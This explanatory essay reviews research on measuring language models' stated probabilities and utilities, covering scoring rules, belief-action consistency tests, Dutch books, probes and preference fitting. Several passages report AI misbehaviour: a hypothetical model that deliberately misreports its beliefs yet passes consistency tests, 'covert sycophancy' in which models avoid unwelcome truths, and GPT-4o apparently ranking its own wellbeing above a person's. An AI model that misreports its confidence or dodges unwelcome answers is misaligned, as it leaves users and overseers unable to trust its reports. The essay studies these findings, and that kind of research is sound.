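The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. The model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of possibilities. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that its stated confidence therefore depends partly on chance, so a model that answers 80% now may answer 70% next time. Some prompts offer phrases instead of numbers. The one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

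A questioner who can see the weights doesn't need the draw. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask a yes-or-no question and calculate

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model puts 0.60 on "yes", 0.15 on "no" and the rest on other words, the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Keeling and Street object that these token probabilities are probabilities of words, and that it is unclear how to infer the model's confidence in a claim from them.

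Repeated sampling requires only the model's answers. If the model says the operation will succeed in 80 conversations out of 100, the questioner records 80%. But this figure depends on the temperature, T, a setting that raises the odds of one answer against another to the power 1/T. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) at a temperature of 1 become 16 to 1 (94%) at 0.5 and 2 to 1 (67%) at 2. Another common setting leaves out the least likely words and could turn the 80% into 100%. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no words left out, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. For example, a model that was 80% sure of success and always gave the more likely answer would predict success every time.

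Bets are another way to elicit a model's probabilities. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and bets under 1,000 about 74%, so bet size was informative. Earlier results were worse. When *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its own answers, the model gave even odds 81% of the time in response to a short version of the question. Making bets public can also matter. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models' bets differed from the confidence in their private reasoning most often when the bets were public, in about 20% of the cases where that reasoning included a number.

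Finally, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a question. The probe uses them to predict something, such as whether a statement is true.

### Why a scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty

Scoring rules work only if the respondent wants the payment, and nobody knows how much a language model values a score or what else it values. Yamin and colleagues add that it is hard to offer a model a credible reward in a simulated task.

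Suppose training has left a model with a taste for sounding confident, so that its utility is the quadratic score plus 0.2 × r, where r is the probability it reports. If it believes p, it maximises

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + 0.2 × r

and its best report is p + 0.1. It says 0.8 when it believes 0.7. A questioner who knew about the 0.2 could correct for it, but that would require knowing the model's utilities already.

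Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers about as much as asking again did, while Llama 4 Scout's answers moved considerably more. The stable answers may be honest, but a model that consistently exaggerated would also give stable answers.

### Two tests that don't need the utilities

Yamin and colleagues instead check a model's stated beliefs against its actions. They ask the model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, what it would do about the same patient. They then compare both answers with the true diagnosis.

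The first test is whether the stated belief contains everything the model knows about the diagnosis. Take 100 patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of disease. It diagnoses the disease in 20 of them, of whom 12 have it, and does not in the other 80, of whom 18 have it. The rates are 60% and 22.5%, so the model could tell these patients apart even though it gave them all the same number. If the number were a full summary, the rate would be the same in both groups. Formally, with p for the stated belief, a for the action and θ for the truth,

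P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

The belief doesn't have to be accurate. If half of the 100 patients had the disease, the model would be badly calibrated but would still pass, as long as the rate was 50% in both groups.

The model doesn't have to be perfectly rational either. Yamin and colleagues assume only that it chooses the probability q(a) of each action to maximise

Σ q(a) × [p × u(a, disease) + (1 − p) × u(a, no disease)] − C(q)

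The first part is ordinary expected utility, and C is a penalty that can make the model spread its choices, so that it sometimes takes the second-best action. The patient's details affect the choice only through p, so each action is equally likely for any two patients with the same p. Once we know p, the action tells us nothing more about the patient. The utilities may depend on the action and the disease but not on the patient's other details. Otherwise we could explain any behaviour by assigning a high utility to whatever the model does with each patient.

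A model that picked its numbers and its actions at random would pass this test, so there is a second. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the disease is present. Let d(a) be u(a, disease) − u(a, no disease). Then for any p lower than p′,

Σ q(a | p) × d(a) ≤ Σ q(a | p′) × d(a)

For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. At a stated probability of 20%, a model diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 20% and rules out the disease in 70%. Weighting these shares by d gives a sum of 0.2. At 60%, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the sum rises to 0.65, so the model passes. Because nobody knows the real values of d, a program searches for any values that make the sum rise from each band of stated probabilities to the next, and the model fails if there are none.

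Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests cover everything this kind of data can show about whether a near-rational agent could hold the stated beliefs.

### What the tests found

The experiment used four diagnosis tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real records. The other two, on fever and crying, used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built. For each task, GPT-5 (at two reasoning levels), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout received 200 cases, with each case repeated five times. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

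All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much these failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated belief alone, then from the belief and the action together.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks with a clear pass on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
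| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error on the average improvement included zero. The task mattered as much as the model: the average improvement was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't make any model pass, which makes sense because adjusting a number can't restore information that the model left out of it.

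Of the 16 combinations, 9 clearly passed the second test. Another six, including all four models on diabetes, were consistent with choices that shifted only weakly or not at all. The remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed. For the strongest models, then, the stated probability explains the decision fairly well but not completely.

A model can pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. For example, a model might always report half the probability it believes, reporting 40% when it believes 80%. Its reports would separate the patients exactly as its beliefs do, so its action would add no information beyond the report, and it would still diagnose more often as the report rises. An observer would conclude that it is willing to diagnose on weak evidence. As with the wife's bets on her husband's recovery, a distorted belief and a matching distortion in the utilities cancel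 out. Comparing the reports with the patients' actual diagnoses might expose the halving, but only if the model's real beliefs were roughly calibrated.

### Models bidding for work

An overconfident model can make bad decisions even if it acts on exactly the probabilities it reports. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

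In a second experiment, the models played contractors. Each was offered nine contracts in a row and, for each one it accepted, earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all the models or none of them had solved, and ran all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of all the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one that knew its own abilities perfectly would average $4.50.

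After nine contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only slightly less confident, but it accepted far fewer contracts and its profits rose. By the fifth contract, it had reached the ideal acceptance rate of about half.

Given their estimates, the models chose approximately rationally. For each level of winnings, Barkan and colleagues found the stated probability that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, and these thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions. They also give the model's utility for money, because a model exactly at its threshold t should be indifferent:

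t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is its winnings so far. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only when its stated chance is above 60%. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, u(−1) must be −1.5, so losing a dollar is one and a half times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. But if this model says 75% for tasks that it solves half the time, it accepts them expecting to make 50 cents each and on average makes nothing.

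The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. Because Barkan and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the decisions, a model that accepted 95% of contracts would match some threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever probabilities it gave. A model that has just written "65%" can also make its decision fit that number. The researchers also instructed the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may explain some of the risk aversion.

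More experience with a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates. On longer software problems, where models updated their estimates after every step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

### Betting against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the site's own probabilities as market prices and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 30% probability should bet that it will happen if the market price is 20%. Even the most consistent model bet in line with its stated probabilities no more than 79% of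 the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a simple event like a fair coin toss, so they understood the task. The market price may have distorted the results, because it is evidence about the event and the instructions called the market fair. A model that treated the price as reliable would move its own estimate most of the way towards it. This wouldn't reverse the correct bet, but it would leave the estimate so close to the price that minor influences could decide the direction. Chance alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the models still bet in the same direction 85 to 90% of the time when Pal and colleagues changed the utility function the models were supposed to maximise.

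### Whether the tasks or the measures explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines consistency. Suppose a model bets as though its probability were half of what it states. If its stated probability is 40% and the market's is 30%, it acts on 20% and bets against the event. Pal and colleagues count this as a mismatch because they require the numbers to match in size. But the model becomes more willing to bet on the event as its stated probability rises, which is all that Yamin and colleagues' monotonicity test requires. Barkan and colleagues fit the threshold to each model's decisions, so their approach is closer to Yamin and colleagues'.

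The result also depends on how the model's confidence is measured. In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, a user tells the model that its answer is wrong. A consistent model should stick more often to the answers it is more confident in, and they scored this from −1 (the opposite pattern) to 1. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling and −0.89 when they used token probabilities, though its behaviour was much the same in both cases.

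Timing may explain some of the rest. Barkan and colleagues asked for the belief and the decision together, so a model could make them agree. When a model gives them separately, it may reason its way to a different belief before it acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, interrupted models after some initial reasoning, continued the reasoning from that point several times and compared the resulting beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

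Their main experiment comes closest to settling the conflict. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, namely screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Three kinds of decision question were equivalent. One could tell the model to act above a probability of 33%, another that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third that it was taking a bet at 2 to 1.

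Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's belief about the case, lay behind all 16 answers. For a decision to act or not, they used

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

with α and β fitted to each question. If the model has no consistent belief, no value of z will predict its other answers. For the most capable models, a z inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and the reverse was also true. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number didn't help. Weaker models did much worse.

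Stated probabilities measured z fairly well, especially in capable models, whose answers to the three equivalent wordings also conflicted less often. In some weaker models, the answers to different wordings seemed to reflect the same belief on different scales. Such a model could give a probability of 60% and refuse a bet that 60% would justify, even though both answers reflect the same belief. It would fail Pal and colleagues' test for much the same reason as the model that bets on half its stated probability.

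So the measures and the models' ability both seem to matter, and the tasks probably matter less, since Smolin and Wilder found the same pattern in all three areas. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because Barkan and colleagues got their favourable result with models of about the same generation as Pal and colleagues'. The stricter standard is the relevant one for an assistant, because comparing a model's 0.8 with a patient's threshold of 0.7 requires a number that is right in size as well as one that rises and falls with the model's belief.

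### Whether the probabilities fit together

A model's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in the same ways as people's. A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the odds a model's probabilities imply, that makes money whatever happens. One exists exactly when those probabilities contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer and older models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

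Researchers asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the next and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the first two sum to 0.7833. At these prices, someone could buy a third of a unit of each separate bet, sell a third of a unit of the combined one, and make (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011, for certain. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities consistent, which is to raise the first two and lower the third by about 0.011 each.

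By this measure, the average inconsistency ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast better, although a perfectly coherent model can still be wrong.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities much less coherent, in some cases increasing the inconsistency about tenfold. The largest effects came from notes that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of around 70%. An assistant should therefore ask for a medical forecast in a conversation that leaves out the patient's hopes. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the inconsistency, which is useful but may show only that the model can make its answers agree when it gives them together.

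Models can also fail to update their beliefs correctly on new evidence. Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest. They compared the new answer with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own earlier probabilities. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least consistent. For most models, the estimate from the full record was less accurate than the one from the partial record. The researchers took each estimate from the probability the model assigned to a one-letter answer, so the models had no chance to reason first.

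Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence by checking whether a model's overall probability of disease matched the average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

Repeating questions can also show whether a model has a stable position. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) used questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain contradictory answers. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models retrained on a narrow task often did, so one confident answer from such a model is weak evidence of what it would answer next time.

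### Activation readings and stated confidence

A probe might reveal something a model doesn't report. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted an error in an earlier step. They trained a probe to tell the corrupted problems from clean ones. When it compared one of each, the probe gave the corrupted problem the higher score more than 98% of the time. It also worked on kinds of error it hadn't seen in training.

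The models' answers included no such warning. Models answering without extended reasoning never expressed doubt, and when the experimenters asked for confidence scores, the scores clustered at both ends of the scale. Answers with the lowest scores were wrong about as often as those with the highest.

This seems to show that the models detected the error without reporting it, but the probe was no better than guessing at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. When Goel and colleagues had a model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged errors far less often, yet accuracy didn't improve to match. The activations contained information about the error, but the model may not have been using it. More generally, Yamin and colleagues note that researchers train probes on correct labels and so add information of their own. A probe therefore shows what someone could work out from the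 activations, which may be more than the model believes.

Stated confidence performed poorly here, but this doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities are good measurements in capable models. Goel and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they asked about a mistake in the model's own work rather than about a patient or a stock.

Test results can also go out of date when developers update a model, so developers need to retest its stated probabilities after each update. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts and measured how well each judged whether it could answer a question. The training made every model more accurate, but six of the seven became worse at judging which questions they could answer. One model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, while its judgements went from moderately good to barely better than chance. Further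 training on the judgements themselves reversed the decline and preserved most of the new knowledge.

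## Finding the utilities an AI system acts on

A language model that gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease may or may not diagnose her, depending on how much worse it rates a missed case than a false alarm. To find this out, a hospital could ask the model what it values, have it choose between outcomes described in a sentence or two, or observe its decisions about patients and work out which utilities would explain them. These methods often give different answers for the same model.

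### Asking a model what it values

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more to them. They used the answers to rank 16 values for each model, then ranked the same values again by the model's choices in 3,000 imaginary dilemmas where the values conflicted.

When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings agreed well for some models and badly for others. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" in the first part, and the models did so in 48 to 100% of comparisons. The ranking from the remaining answers matched the ranking from the dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because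 they made too few clear choices to produce a reliable ranking.

A model's stated values are more informative if "no preference" is an allowed answer. Forcing a choice in the dilemmas is easier to justify, because a system in control of something usually has to do one thing or another.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices fit the ranking less well, and did so consistently for the Claude models. If the ranking had described what the model was already pursuing, the instruction should not have reduced the fit.

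### Choosing between described outcomes

*Utility Engineering* uses the second method. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders.

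They then fitted a utility scale to the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies a little each time, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the language model picks whichever outcome comes out higher. Then

Probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4, and both variances are 0.18. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. A program finds the means and variances that best reproduce the choices, and the researchers check them on comparisons the program hasn't seen. A language model that answered at random, or that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit badly.

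The spacing on this scale comes from how often the model chooses one outcome over another, whereas in a standard gamble it comes from the risks someone would accept. The two spacings can differ, so the researchers also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. They included gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the outcomes and fitted a utility to each. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and $0 a utility of −0.4, the gamble should have a utility of 0.2. They also tested events with no stated odds. For example, a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should have about the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model considers each one.

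For both kinds of gamble, the gap between the fitted and expected utilities shrank as models became more capable. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as about ten Christians' lives. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each group X:

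U(N lives in X) = a × ln(N) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each group. If two countries have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by a × ln(10), or 2.3a. When a is small, this may reflect only a weak preference. With a at 0.1 and the same variances as before, the difference is 0.23, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 65% of the time. The ratio is large because such a model hardly cares how many lives it saves.

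### When a model can decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, using 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, GPT-4o again valued some lives above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs such answers in response to the question, much as Slovic argued that people do.

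Minor changes in format also affected the answers. Five models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answer options in reverse, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. Asking models to explain their reasoning before rating job applicants' cover letters changed some of the ratings considerably.

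*Utility Engineering*, which came out shortly before, had addressed part of this criticism. It translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

The researchers also argue that a model that always answers "A", even when the options are swapped, may be expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50-50 preference, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

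Averaging corrects for option order but not for the missing neutral option. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced answers should have averaged to a tie. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions, and a ranking still appeared, so the model seems somewhat inclined to favour certain countries. But we can infer little from this about how it would divide an aid budget if it could split the money equally. The model may also have learned in training to answer "no preference", and people, too, often deny biases that show up in their choices.

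### Later tests of the fitted utilities

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the basic finding with seven newer models. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. The fit is therefore fairly well established, and later research has mostly been about how much we can conclude from it.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, arranged seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

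| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows steadily with scale. Reasoning helped all three models. The 41% pass rate shows that a utility scale can fit a fixed list of outcomes well and still be a poor guide to variations on them. It doesn't mean that most of the model's preferences are meaningless, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure.

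Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. A model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, supposedly for a competition. If it won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the version written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%), which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

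The models could write better than they did without encouragement. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Harmful prizes made the writing worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons with text written for no stated prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. The experiment supports this, but in three of the four sets of outcomes, both prizes saved lives, and only the religion, nationality or animal species differed. A person might prefer one of two good causes without writing a better essay for it. The fourth set, on government policies, doesn't have this problem.

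### Making a model do what it chooses

In most of these comparisons, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between tasks from different occupations.

The models were more likely to choose the short version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The size of this effect implies that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing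 someone by not answering.

Such choices may still depend on beliefs that nobody elicited. A model might choose the shorter list because it dislikes tedium or because it expects to make mistakes in the longer one. If it avoids stating an unwelcome truth, it may just expect that doing so won't help.

The study also gives mixed evidence that more capable models are more coherent. More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions (a correlation of −0.67). However, some weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which can itself produce circular preferences. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. For the work tasks, it was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion and no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because preferences that depend on position are incoherent whatever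 the cause. This is reasonable for judging how a model behaves, but less so for judging whether values become more coherent as models improve.

### Fitting costs to decisions

The third method uses decisions with uncertain outcomes. Since different beliefs can explain the same choice, the questioner must also measure the beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They used the same models and diagnosis tasks as the group's earlier work on stated beliefs, and again asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

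As with the action threshold, if a patient has the disease with probability p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and ruling it out has an expected loss of p × M, where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. Here the model can also defer, with a loss of D.

Suppose the loss is F = 1 for a false alarm, M = 4 for a miss and D = 0.5 for deferring. The model should diagnose the condition when its probability p is above 1 − D/F, or 50%, rule it out when p is below D/M, or 12.5%, and defer in between. An observer who saw these two cutoffs could infer that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and that deferring is half as bad as one.

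The observer couldn't find the costs themselves, because both cutoffs depend only on the ratios between costs. Costs of 2, 8 and 1 would produce the same cutoffs. This is the usual freedom to choose the unit of a utility scale.

Real decisions aren't perfectly consistent, so Yamin and colleagues assume that the probability of each action is proportional to

exp(−expected cost / β)

where a larger β means more random choices. At p = 0.3, the expected costs in our example are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5. If β is 0.5, the model defers 52% of the time, diagnoses 35% and rules out 13%. Doubling both the costs and β changes nothing, so more data about the randomness wouldn't reveal the absolute costs either. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1, find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely, and report only the ratios M/F and D/F.

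The formula also assumes that deferring is equally bad whether or not the patient is ill. This may be wrong if delay is dangerous for a sick patient and merely inconvenient for a healthy one. Allowing for the difference would require a third ratio.

Errors in the stated probabilities also affect the fitted ratios. Random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the ratios by at most 2.5%, but a consistent distortion would be more serious. If the model in our example always reported half the probability it actually believed, its cutoffs would appear to be 25% and 6.25%, and the observer would conclude that it considers a miss 12 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of four times.

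### Stated costs and fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the relative costs, first for the task as a whole and then for individual patients. For each set of costs, they used the model's stated probabilities to work out the best action, then counted how often the model had taken it.

| Model | Costs stated for the whole task | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
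|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models' stated costs usually gave more weight to misses, relative to false alarms, than their decisions did. A hospital that relied on the stated costs would expect more diagnoses than it got.

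The models may not have described themselves wrongly, because the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not which costs the model used. A doctor might also say that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and then treat it as only three times as bad. The gap shows that the costs a model gives as right are a poor guide to its decisions, but asking directly which costs it uses might work better.

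The fitted costs also have an advantage because they are tested on the same decisions they were fitted to, though it is probably small with only two ratios to adjust. A bigger problem is that in some tasks the models deferred on nearly every patient. Any sufficiently low deferral cost reproduces that behaviour, so the fitted costs can match the decisions very well even though the decisions give almost no information about the costs of misses and false alarms.

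Utilities are even harder to infer in social situations, because a model's choices depend on what it expects others to do. A model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, because it expects something in return, or because it hasn't thought ahead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games about shared resources and collective risks. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, together with habits such as looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move.

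Values fitted in one game helped to predict choices in the other games, but values from 15 standard preference tests, which mostly measure one concern at a time, did not do so consistently. However, Abels and colleagues assume how a model expects its partner to behave instead of asking the model, so if they assume wrongly, the model could appear selfish or generous when it isn't.

### Telling a model which costs to use

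A hospital may care more about whether a model will adopt the hospital's costs than about the model's own costs. Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model adopts the costs it is given by putting values for F, M and D in the prompt, asking for new decisions and refitting the costs.

They measured progress on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model originally treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt sets the ratio at 8. A new ratio of 4 is then halfway to the target, and 16 overshoots by half the original distance. They counted a shift of 80 to 120% of the distance as approximately on target.

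The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 was the most likely to land near the target with high reasoning and the most likely to fall short with minimal reasoning. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Across the models, the ratio of misses to false alarms moved the wrong way more often than the penalty for deferring did.

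To see what steering had achieved, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model's losses should fall if it adopted the new costs exactly and kept its beliefs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. When they instead used the costs fitted to each model's decisions after steering, the correlation rose to 0.91. They infer that the models mostly failed by adopting the wrong costs, not by making decisions that no costs could explain. The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they predict.

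Retraining is an alternative to prompting. *Utility Engineering* retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a citizens' assembly simulated by another language model. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the new questions were still forced choices between described outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the model would make different decisions about patients.

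### When a probability changes the costs

If beliefs and utilities were separate in these models, giving a model a better probability would improve its decisions without changing its utilities. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding the true probability to the prompt. Decisions became much more consistent with a single set of utilities, matching the fitted utilities 90 to 99% of the time, but these utilities differed from those fitted without the true probability. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

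Predictions that assumed the costs would stay the same therefore failed. Their correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26, so the models expected to gain most from better probabilities tended, if anything, to gain less. When the predictions also allowed the costs to change, the correlation rose to 0.75.

Suppose a model's decisions imply that F is 1, M is 4 and D is 0.1, so that it defers whenever the probability of disease is between 2.5% and 90%. The hospital expects it to defer on a patient at 60%. If adding "60%" to the prompt makes the model act as though D were 0.5, it diagnoses anyone above 50%, including this patient.

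The most revealing version of the experiment gave models their own earlier estimates instead of the true probabilities. This added no outside information about the patient, yet the implied costs again changed substantially. The wording of the prompt may explain this. It asked whether the model could "make a decision", and Yamin and colleagues counted "No" as deferring. A model might interpret this as asking whether the evidence is conclusive when the prompt gives no probability, but simply pick the likelier answer when it does. The change would then come from how the model interprets the question, not from its aversion to deferring.

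The hospital can't assume that utilities measured with one kind of prompt will hold with another. If it plans to supply probabilities from a separate forecasting system, it should estimate the utilities from decisions the AI makes when given those probabilities, and test them again if the prompt changes.

### Treating an AI system as a principal

These results also matter if the AI system is itself the principal. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's preferences might support claims about its welfare and provide a basis for trade between humans and AI systems. They take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status, and a tendency to choose one task over another doesn't settle that question.

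Even if a model has interests, they would be hard to identify. GPT-4o appeared to prefer its own wellbeing to an American's in the same kind of forced comparison that produced its ranking of countries, and that ranking disappeared when the model could answer "No preference". Khan and colleagues tried the neutral option only with countries, so we don't know whether the preference for itself would disappear too. Zhou and Ackerman's results also make it doubtful that getting a highly ranked outcome matters to a model the way getting something they want matters to a person.

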